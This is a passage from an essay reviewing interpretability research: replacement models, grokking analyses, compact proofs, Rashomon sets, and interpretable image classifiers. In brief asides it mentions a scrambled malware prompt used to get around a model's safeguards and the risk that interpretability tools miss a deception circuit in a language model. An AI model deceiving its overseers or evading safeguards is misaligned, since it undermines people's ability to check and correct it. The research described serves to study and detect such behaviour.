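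*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) substitutes sparse components for both the MLP and the attention layers of a chess-playing network. Each substitute accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the output it replaced, so nearly 40% could be missing at the worst layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator without adding any error terms, and the resulting model produced broadly similar but not identical pictures. This is impressive, but many small errors that barely affect a picture might change a loan decision from approval to refusal.

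The highest figure for a language model comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which studied models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The replacement for the smallest model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The 50% figure came from prompts on which the original model was unsure, so the two figures do not show that transcoders have improved from 50% to nearly 100%.

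The paper also draws a questionable conclusion from this figure. It found no circuits for extracting information in the smallest model, and it says the 98.7% match rules out a poor replacement as the reason. But a replacement can match the original's tokens and still lack one of its mechanisms. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and warn that it matters most when researchers look for something dangerous. Researchers might find no circuit for deception in a replacement model when the original has one. Barez and colleagues suggest training replacements to respond to interventions as the original does, which would at least reward them for sharing its mechanisms.

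### Adding on a clock

For small networks, researchers have come much closer to an explanation that could replace the model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first, and began to get nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

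The method it learned resembles turning the hand of a clock with 113 positions. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and reads off where the hand ends up. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

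sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer. But at a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high. For 100 + 20 at frequency 14, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, however, 15 scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high at all five.

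Nanda and colleagues worked this out from the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into waves, to the table that converts input numbers into activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights connecting the 512 neurons to the possible answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activity along each pattern closely followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), as expected from the identities, and this accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

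They also found that a simple formula with one frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well. When they replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) rose by only 3%, and the accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing all the others cut it by 70%. The explanation therefore did slightly better than the network, presumably because it left out some noise.

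This explanation is good enough to replace the model, although the network was never needed for the task, since a pocket calculator can do the same sum. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes an even simpler network whose working weights can be written down from a formula, without any training. The explanation was still useful for studying how the network learned, which the formula for modular addition alone could not reveal. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the finished mechanism to look for traces of it earlier in training. They found that the mechanism had formed gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorising, and that the sudden improvement came later, as the memorised answers faded.

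The simple formulas did not closely fit 79 neurons, although the researchers called the analysis complete. A formula fitted to a neuron also describes its output better than it describes how the weights produce that output. Even a verified explanation of one network could be wrong about another trained on the same task, because the two may use different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts how Zhong and colleagues found networks that used a different algorithm, which they named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" above, and networks that ran several algorithms in parallel.

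Other tasks call for different mathematics. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), researchers still have a better explanation of these algorithms than of how training produces them.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

An explanation that cannot replace a model can still help prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 17 million) proves how accurate it is without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a great deal of computation and would be impossible for a network with longer inputs.

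The researchers found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy whatever they attend to. This explanation lets a proof cover many inputs at once. If the attention to a number hardly depends on its position, for example, the proof doesn't need a separate case for every ordering of the same four numbers. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the unexplained parts combine to produce a wrong answer.

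The researchers tried 102 versions of such a proof. These three show the pattern.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into its separate paths and check each one | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the account of what those paths do | 70.2% | 2 million |

The networks get 99.9% of inputs right, but the shortest of the three proofs guarantees only 70.2%, because the account of the mechanism isn't fully accurate and the proof makes pessimistic assumptions about the rest. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful accounts give better guarantees, so the guarantee measures how good an explanation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend it as a test for any mechanistic explanation because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

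The measure is imperfect because the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Omitting one mathematical trick from the shortest proof in the table lowers the guarantee to 35%, with little change in the proof's length. The main obstacle to proving useful guarantees for larger models is noise with no recognisable structure. This noise may be small in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst combination of noise from every component, and the total can quickly grow until the guarantee is worthless.

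These proofs avoid the fidelity dilemma. The explanation behind the 70.2% figure is imperfect and could not replace the network, but the guarantee is true of the network itself, for all 17 million inputs taken together. Such a guarantee would be less useful to a refused applicant, because even if she knew the bank's network was right about at least 70% of applicants, she wouldn't know whether it was right about her.

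### Turning networks into programs

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system meant to automatically replace a neural network with a readable program. MIPS trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates a set of numbers called its hidden state. It looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies the network's weights without changing its behaviour, and tries to convert it into a short Python program.

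The conversion depends on finding that the hidden state takes only certain values. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits, the current digit of the answer and whether to carry a one. In other networks, the states lie on an evenly spaced grid and stand for whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. Once MIPS has identified the states, it can write the network as a lookup table and search for a short formula that gives the same entries.

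MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks could learn perfectly, so in each of the 30 cases where MIPS failed, a network could do the task but MIPS could not turn that network into a program.

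Where MIPS succeeds, the second half of the dilemma is no longer an objection. People can replace the network with the program, which they can read and check, and Rudin would presumably approve. The program doesn't have to follow the same steps as the network, because the network no longer makes any decisions. But MIPS trains its own networks and deliberately keeps them small, so it is unlikely to help a bank convert a large network it already uses.

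### Can a short explanation cover a large model?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that success with small networks will carry over to large ones. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's similar remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a photograph, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

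They add that a summary loses the rare cases first. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months identifying a group of components that seemed to perform a particular task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

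This is Rudin's dilemma again, with a reason to expect that explanations of large models will always be imperfect. The argument from size alone is weaker than it looks, because a large network can use a simple method. The network that adds modulo 113 has roughly 225,000 weights, but five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry describe nearly everything it does. However, a program far simpler than the network can do the same job, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict.

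Large language models seem less compressible, even when they do arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the total along one path, works out the last digit along another, and combines the results to get 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, whereas adding the 6 to itself would have given 92. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features play a prominent part in adding two-digit numbers, so a full account of how it adds them would be very long, even though one line of code can add any two numbers.

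The work on addition also showed how easily researchers mislabel features. Because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all of them. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on samples of text. For example, they had labelled a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as one for any sum that ends in 5. Most features of a language model concern subjects where no such check is possible, and the researchers expect their labels for those features to be worse.

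The objection about rare cases is the more serious one for high-stakes decisions. For example, the graph was least informative about the scrambled request for malware, a strange prompt that somebody might actually use to get around a model's safeguards. A defender of circuit tracing can reply that the failure was at least visible, because the error terms showed which words the explanation could not handle. A surrogate for the bank's network gives no comparable record of which internal steps it misses. This is a real advantage, but error terms reveal only one kind of mistake. They measure how far the transcoder's outputs are from the real ones, so they would be zero for a transcoder that matched every output through a different computation. Barez and colleagues also note that researchers can't easily estimate how much a simplified account leaves out when they don't understand the original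 computation.

Researchers also rarely have to explain everything about a model at once. A paragraph has to compress terabytes only if it is supposed to predict all of the model's behaviour, and much narrower claims can be exactly true. Haiku did answer "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced Texas with California, and nothing about the rest of the model could make that false. Someone who wants to know whether a model used a particular step on a particular occasion may be able to find out without understanding the other steps. But even together, narrow claims don't by themselves provide assurance about cases that nobody has examined.

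A short description can also be true of a whole model without being able to replace it. For example, the claim that an applicant's postcode never affects the decision of the bank's network could be true for every possible applicant, but nobody could use it to decide who gets a loan. Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original therefore holds only for explanations meant to reproduce all of the model's outputs.

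Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that some higher-level descriptions are worth having. They point out that meteorologists don't track every molecule, and argue that AI researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons instead of individual circuits. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which finds such patterns and uses them to control a model. Their dispute with mechanistic interpretability is partly about where to start, since researchers could also reach a high-level description by finding circuits and grouping them. Either way, somebody has to check that the description holds in unusual cases. For a large network, it is much harder to establish that the postcode never matters than that it did not matter in a particular set of a thousand applications.

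## Whether an interpretable model could be built instead

If the bank could have used a readable model that predicts just as well, it matters much less how faithfully anyone can describe its network. Rudin claims that somebody could build such a model for most high-stakes decisions. Her argument is mainly statistical and works best for decisions like the loan. David Krueger, an AI researcher, has made a looser argument aimed directly at mechanistic interpretability, which would extend her conclusion to much more general systems.

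### The Rashomon set

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title in 2001 for a common situation in data analysis, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of such models formally. Let F be a class of models, let L(f) be the average loss of a model f on the data (for example, the share of past applicants it misclassifies), and let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

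R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose loss is within ε of the best. If a bank's best model misclassifies 20% of past applicants and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 21%. F can include several types of model, such as networks, decision trees and points rules. The Rashomon ratio is the size of the set divided by the size of F, or the fraction of models in F that are good.

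Rudin argues that a large set of good models probably contains one that people can read. The simplest version of the argument treats the readable models as a random sample of F. They aren't one, and Semenova and colleagues call this version artificial. If they were, and 1% of the models in F were good, the chance that k readable models include at least one good one would be 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which passes 99% when k is 459. If only 0.1% were good, reaching 99% would take about 4,600 readable models. That is still not many, since there are 21³ = 9,261 ways to assign whole-number points between −10 and 10 to just three conditions.

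Their more realistic version uses the distance between models, measured by how much their outputs differ. It requires that every good complex model have a simple model within some small distance δ, and that the loss be smooth, so that moving a distance δ changes it by at most Kδ for some constant K. The simple neighbour of a good model then has a loss at most Kδ higher, so if the good model is well inside the Rashomon set, its neighbour is in the set too. A larger set has room for more such pairs. But if the simple models are all bunched in one corner of F, even a large set may contain none of them.

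Mathematicians have proved that some classes of simple functions can approximate every function in a larger class. For example, for any function with outputs between 0 and 1, there is a function taking only N values that stays within 1/(2N) of it. Ten values are therefore enough to get within five percentage points of every risk estimate the bank's network makes.

This example also shows a weakness in the argument, because a function with ten values might sort applicants into ten groups in a way that nobody can follow. Semenova and colleagues measure simplicity by technical properties of a class of models, such as how many it contains. Rudin (2025), by contrast, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, has in mind a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. A theorem about small classes of functions doesn't guarantee that anyone can write a model that short.

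Semenova and colleagues also admit that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest an indirect test in which several standard algorithms are run on the same data. If these all do about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching it for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile. The test takes little effort because software for the standard algorithms already exists.

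Failing to find an accurate interpretable model is weak evidence that none exists. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires complexity, but Rudin thinks the tools of his time misled him. He judged decision trees by CART, a 1984 algorithm that grows a tree by rules of thumb without searching for the best tree overall. Newer algorithms find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes. In *Beyond the black box* (2024), an SPIE interview, Rudin says her laboratory can list all the good small trees for a dataset.

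### Why noise helps

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why data about people tend to have large Rashomon sets. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the outcomes. For example, two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses her job, which no model can predict from the records.

Their explanation has four steps:

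1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case.
2. A model's performance on its training data therefore becomes a worse guide to its performance on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test models on data they have held back, so they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is good, which makes it more likely that some even simpler model is good too.

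Noise in the outcomes makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of applicants and a points rule misclassifies 12%. If each applicant's outcome is then flipped with a probability of 20%, the network's error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% and the points rule's becomes 27.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. The variance of the loss, which is p(1 − p) for an error rate p, roughly doubles for the network, from 0.09 to 0.19. In a test on 1,000 applicants, the typical sampling error in the network's measured error rate rises from about 0.9 points to 1.4, which is larger than the 1.2-point gap.

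Semenova and colleagues prove that variance rises for several kinds of noise, including noise that affects some groups more than others. They prove the fourth step for decision trees, assuming mainly that every branch of a good tree ends in a group the tree classifies correctly by a clear margin, and that some variables are too uninformative to support a good tree alone. In the 19 real datasets they checked, the fraction of good models fell as the class of models became more complex. When they added artificial noise to 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets still rests mostly on experiments.

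The argument depends heavily on the third step, the test on held-back data. In the fourth step, "good" means close to the best model in the same class, so a very simple class could have a high fraction of good models because they all predict equally badly. Only the third step rules this out, and its result depends on the amount of data as well as on noise. In Semenova and colleagues' bound, the main term shrinks as the square root of the number of cases grows. A bank with ten million loan records can therefore support a more complicated model than a bank with ten thousand. More records wouldn't restore the original gap in accuracy, though. In the calculation above, the gap would stay at 1.2 points.

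In a large Rashomon set, models that are equally accurate overall may disagree about the applicant. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies such disagreement in predictions of reoffending, and notes that listing the whole set is generally infeasible. If one points rule refuses her and an equally accurate one approves her, she can check that the bank applied its rule correctly, but the bank can't justify choosing that rule over the other by its accuracy. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage because experts can pick the model they find fairest or easiest to interpret. That seems right if they do so openly, but a bank could also pick whichever model suits it.

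### Credit scores and manholes

Rudin's evidence from lending comes from FICO's 2018 competition, the one she criticises for telling entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data. She and her colleagues entered an interpretable model, which won the FICO Recognition Prize. It was an additive model, which has the form

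score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

Each variable has its own curve g, so an applicant could look up how much her credit use added to her score. The curves can bend, unlike the straight lines in a plain weighted sum. Rudin gives no accuracy figures for the comparison, and one dataset can't answer the question for every lender. The case is still informative because the organisers had assumed that an accurate model would need explaining.

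Rudin's other main example is a project to maintain New York City's power grid, which she joined in 2007. The team had to predict fires and explosions in manholes from very messy data, including dispatchers' typed notes and cable records from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and more complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin recalls that her first black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models and showed them to the power company's engineers, they helped correct both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes.

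Some of that improvement came from better data, so a black box trained on the corrected data might have improved too. The project is better evidence that readable models help people find mistakes. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't show this benefit, which may matter more than a difference of 1%.

Both examples come from Rudin's own work, so a sceptic could suspect that she remembers her successes better than her failures. She also claims more broadly that, on tables of meaningful variables, how a single algorithm is tuned often matters more than which algorithm is used. She thinks published comparisons exaggerate the differences between algorithms, because reviewers often reject papers that report little or no gain.

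Even a 1% difference would create a problem for her proposed mandate, which applies only when an interpretable model performs at the same level as the black box. For a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, one percentage point is 1,000 decisions. A regulator would have to say how large a difference, ε, still counts as the same level, and a vendor selling a black box would argue for a very small ε.

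### Beyond tables of meaningful variables

Rudin doesn't claim that small models can do everything. In her 2025 paper, she distinguishes noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She says that enormously complicated networks dominate work on images and language because those problems aren't noisy, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for them. Her original essay stressed a second condition, that the variables have natural meanings, as age and missed payments do, unlike single pixels.

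The two conditions often go together, but not always.

| | Meaningful variables | Raw pixels or text |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy outcome | Will this borrower default? | Will this patient develop cancer within five years, judging by her mammogram? |
| Input settles the answer | Does this applicant meet a written eligibility rule? | Does this photograph show a chair? |

Language models are hard to place in Rudin's division between problems with and without noise. She lists language among the problems without noise, but predicting the next token is noisy by her own definition, since many words could follow "the bank refused". Noise alone, however, doesn't ensure that a simple model can perform well. Rudin's theory also requires a class of simple models that can come close to the complex ones, and nobody has found such a class for raw text.

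In her interview with AIhub in August 2026, Rudin said that nobody can yet build an interpretable large language model, because it isn't clear what "interpretable" would mean for such a system. She called this an important direction for future work. Without a definition, researchers can't choose a constraint to impose during training or test whether it would reduce accuracy.

Her mandate would therefore not stop a company from deploying a language model for a task that no interpretable model can do. At most, the company would have to report how well interpretable methods performed. A vendor could never prove that no interpretable alternative exists, because nobody can search every possible model. Regulators would have to decide how hard a vendor must look for one. People affected by a language model deployed this way would have to rely on explanations of a black box, and they most need those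 explanations to be faithful.

However, the mandate depends on the task as well as the type of model. It would rule out using a language model to decide loans if a points rule were as accurate on the same records. But if the bank used the language model to summarise a letter in which the applicant explains her missed payment, there might be no interpretable alternative. Rudin is fairly relaxed about black boxes whose output a person can verify or correct afterwards. Her example is software that outlines organs in medical images, and a loan officer could similarly check a summary against the letter.

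### Cars and elephants

Rudin's theory gives little reason to expect a simple substitute for a language model. In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) argues that if mechanistic interpretability could make such a model understandable, people should consider building an understandable one directly.

Krueger imagines someone who wants a safe car and has a broken-down car and a perfectly healthy elephant. They could repair the car, or study the elephant and tinker with it until it behaved predictably. Repairing the car stands for designing AI systems out of parts that people understand, an approach Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Tinkering with the elephant stands for mechanistic interpretability.

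The argument is a dilemma. If networks work by simple principles that people can recognise, engineers could try to build systems from those principles, and extracting the principles from a trained network isn't obviously easier. If networks don't work by such principles, reverse engineering won't make them understandable. Either way, mechanistic interpretability is probably not the best route to a capable system that people understand. Krueger calls the argument "handwavy" and concludes only that building understandable systems may be better and deserves serious consideration.

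Koen Holtman, commenting on Krueger's post, compares a neural network to a program that an amateur has adjusted until it passes every test. He says that software engineers who need to prove a program safe gave up long ago on trying to do this with such code, and write a clean program instead.

In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, Krueger compares two approaches. Developers can use deep learning to build an advanced system that nobody understands well and then try to understand it, or they can carefully design a less advanced system that is well understood and then try to make it more advanced. Competition between developers favours the first approach, while safety favours the second. Krueger suggests pursuing both.

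### Recognising parts and assembling them

Neel Nanda, whose team explained the network that adds modulo 113, objects to the first half of the dilemma. He argues that even if a very capable network consisted of understandable pieces, people might be unable to work out for themselves which pieces to make and how to connect them. Training might still be the easier way to put them together.

Work on image networks supports him. Olah and colleagues understood one curve detector well enough to set its weights by hand, so in that case knowing the principle let them build the part. Building a whole image classifier by hand would be a far larger task. Another commenter, LawrenceC, makes a similar point about GPT-3, a 2020 language model. He says that, in terms of Krueger's analogy, we don't have a broken car to repair, because nobody knows how to build by hand a system that can do many of the things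 GPT-3 does.

Krueger replies that a network's circuits aren't labelled, so finding them is hard work too. Recognising a solution may generally be easier than producing one, as checking a completed sudoku is easier than completing it. But Krueger points out that this helps only if people can reliably recognise a good interpretation. The evidence on that is discouraging, since two research groups have proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. Finding a small circuit can also be infeasible even when checking one is quick.

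Still, that doesn't show that engineers could assemble a network from its parts, since a list of parts doesn't specify how they fit together. But Nanda's side lacks a convincing demonstration. LawrenceC conceded in 2022 that researchers had not extracted from any large network an algorithm that people would have found harder to write themselves. The networks that researchers have since explained most completely perform tasks like modular addition, which programmers could already program.

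### Using a partial explanation

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that Krueger was attacking only the most ambitious form of the field. He argued that researchers can get some evidence about whether a language model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". If he is right, a network could be worth inspecting even if it is too complicated to rebuild from principles.

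Krueger accepts that partial understanding would give some evidence but doubts it would give much, and thinks detecting a lie probably does require understanding such small choices. The speaker who opens *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is similarly sceptical, because the field's work fails to explain much of models' performance. Developers also disagree. AI Frontiers reports that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of it a month later.

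How much understanding is enough depends on the claim. Researchers can confirm a single step, as they did when Haiku answered "Sacramento", but a guarantee about every input is harder. Another commenter, Scott Emmons, asked how anyone could give such a guarantee when the unexplained part of a model might break it. In their proofs, Gross and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the worst about whatever is unexplained, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Greenblatt's reply therefore works for someone looking for signs of trouble, but much less well for someone who has to certify that there is none.

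### What the symbols mean

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that hand-designed AI is not a working alternative to trained networks, comparing it to two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises. He thinks nobody yet knows the principles needed to design a working system by hand, and that the main reason to study trained networks is to learn those principles.

He also argues that giving a part of a system a readable name doesn't make the name accurate. Suppose the bank trains a network to read scanned pay slips and output "stable income" or "unstable income", then applies a short written rule that anyone can follow. If the network has learned to recognise the layout of slips from large employers, "stable income" means "works for a large employer", and the bank gives the applicant a clear but false reason. Wentworth is happy to build readable logic on top of neural networks,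 but he thinks someone must first look inside the network to find out what its outputs mean.

Krueger answers that people could gain confidence in those meanings in other ways, such as better training methods or experiments. The bank could test its network on slips from small employers whose workers have steady jobs. Krueger adds that if nobody knows the principles of intelligence, reverse engineering is also harder, because researchers would have to learn those principles from the network while trying to understand it.

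Wentworth's objection has little force against Rudin's main examples. For example, the entry for a missed payment comes from the bank's records, so its meaning doesn't depend on what a network has learned. A clerk can enter it wrongly, but the applicant can dispute the error. The objection is much stronger for systems that start from images or text, where a network has to turn pixels or words into concepts before a readable rule can use them.

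His point about learning principles also reveals a gap in the dilemma. People may be able to recognise a principle only after seeing a network use it. In that case, they could reverse engineer the network first and build the interpretable model afterwards.

### From Mirai to AsymMirai

Donnelly and colleagues took this route in 2024. They studied Mirai, a black box that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammograms, and derived from it a simpler model, AsymMirai, which relies on differences between the left and right breast. Rudin, discussing her group's work with radiologists, told AIhub that this kind of asymmetry is a new imaging marker that can predict cancer years in advance. She told SPIE that most medical AI imitates what doctors already do, but that interpretable models for mammography can teach radiologists something they didn't know.

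AsymMirai can replace Mirai, just as a program extracted from a small network can replace the network, so it doesn't have to be a faithful account of Mirai. The important test is how well it predicts cancer. A radiologist can also question a high score by comparing the two breasts herself. Whether Rudin's mandate would require a hospital to use AsymMirai depends on how close the two models are in accuracy. If AsymMirai misses cancers that Mirai would have caught, the mandate doesn't apply, and the hospital has to weigh those missed cancers against the value of a score its radiologists can check.

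## Interpretable networks for images and diagnosis

Simple rules don't work on raw pixels. For photographs and medical scans, researchers who favour interpretable models therefore let a neural network process the image but require its prediction to pass through a stage that people can read. At this stage, some designs compare the image with known examples, and others use named concepts such as "bone spur". The earlier layers are still an ordinary deep network, so, as with circuits and surrogates, we can ask whether the account people read matches what the network does.

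### Classifying by resemblance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, presented ProtoPNet, the bird classifier whose explanations Rudin, one of its designers, calls the model's actual computations. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a seven-by-seven grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers, z, that describes one patch of the photograph.
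2. A prototype layer compares every z with stored lists called prototypes, ten for each of 200 species, and keeps each prototype's best match.
3. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

The similarity between a photograph and a prototype p is

s = max over all patches z of log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)),

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

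Training first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights, pushing those between a prototype and other species towards zero, so that the scores depend mainly on what a bird resembles.

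For an image of a red-bellied woodpecker, a user sees that the bird's head matched a prototypical head with a similarity of 6.499 and its wing matched a prototypical wing with a similarity of 4.392. The user can multiply each similarity by its weight and check the total, much as the loan applicant could check her points.

Chen and colleagues compared six versions with the same image networks without prototypes.

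| Image network | Accuracy without prototypes | Accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best networks of the time. But the combined model has three times as many prototypes to read, and one could combine several black boxes too. A loss of 3.5 points might be enough to exempt a vendor from Rudin's mandate.

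### When the network and the viewer disagree

The similarity scores determine ProtoPNet's prediction, so Rudin's fidelity dilemma doesn't apply to them. But the user sees two pictures and has to guess why the network scored them as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether people and ProtoPNet agree about what looks alike.

In their first experiment, they changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes so that a prototype would match an arbitrary part of the bird better than the part it had matched before. In one case, a prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach, although the network still named the right species. They tried this on 200 photographs per network, using the five best-matching prototypes for each photograph. They could shift the match of at least one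 of these prototypes in 99.5% of the photographs for a ResNet-18 version and 93% for a ResNet-34 version.

Someone has to design that kind of noise on purpose, but the problem in the second experiment could arise by accident, which makes it more worrying. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as if they came from a different source, and trained new networks on the mixture. These networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way but only 45% to 50% accurate on the uncompressed originals, so they had evidently learned to use the faint traces that compression leaves. Yet the explanations still showed matching parts of birds and did not show that compression mattered.

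If a hospital scanned most of its cancer patients on one machine, a network could learn to recognise the machine instead of the cancer. Prototypes can reveal a shortcut that people can see. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, shows a skin-lesion classifier with a prototype of the coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor would notice that mistake immediately, but she could not see compression traces or a scanner's characteristic noise.

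Hoffmann and colleagues also tried repairs. Training on deliberately disturbed photographs reduced the success of the first attack from 99.5% to 34% for ResNet-18, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Randomly compressing half of the training photographs, regardless of species, worked better against the second problem. Accuracy was about 75% to 78% with or without compression, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not completely. The second repair takes little effort, but someone has to know about the problem before applying it.

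Other researchers have responded with post-hoc explanations of the prototypes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds them to a finished ProtoPNet. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a matched pair of patches doesn't tell the user whether colour, shape or texture made them similar. They also report that training the same design again can produce different prototypes. They say these networks "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because nobody specifies what a prototype should mean.

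### From x-rays to concepts to grades

A concept bottleneck gives the readable stage its meanings in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns an image x into estimates of named concepts and f turns those estimates into a prediction. In their medical example, x is a knee x-ray, the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the prediction is a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. The training data must include a radiologist's judgement of every concept.

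There are three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training teaches g to predict the concepts from x-rays and teaches f to predict the grade from the radiologists' concepts. *Sequential* training teaches g first and then teaches f using g's estimates, mistakes included. *Joint* training teaches both at once by minimising

error in the prediction + λ × error in the concepts.

A small λ lets the network's concepts become less accurate if that improves its predictions. Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee x-rays and on the same 200 bird species as ProtoPNet, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

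| Training | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
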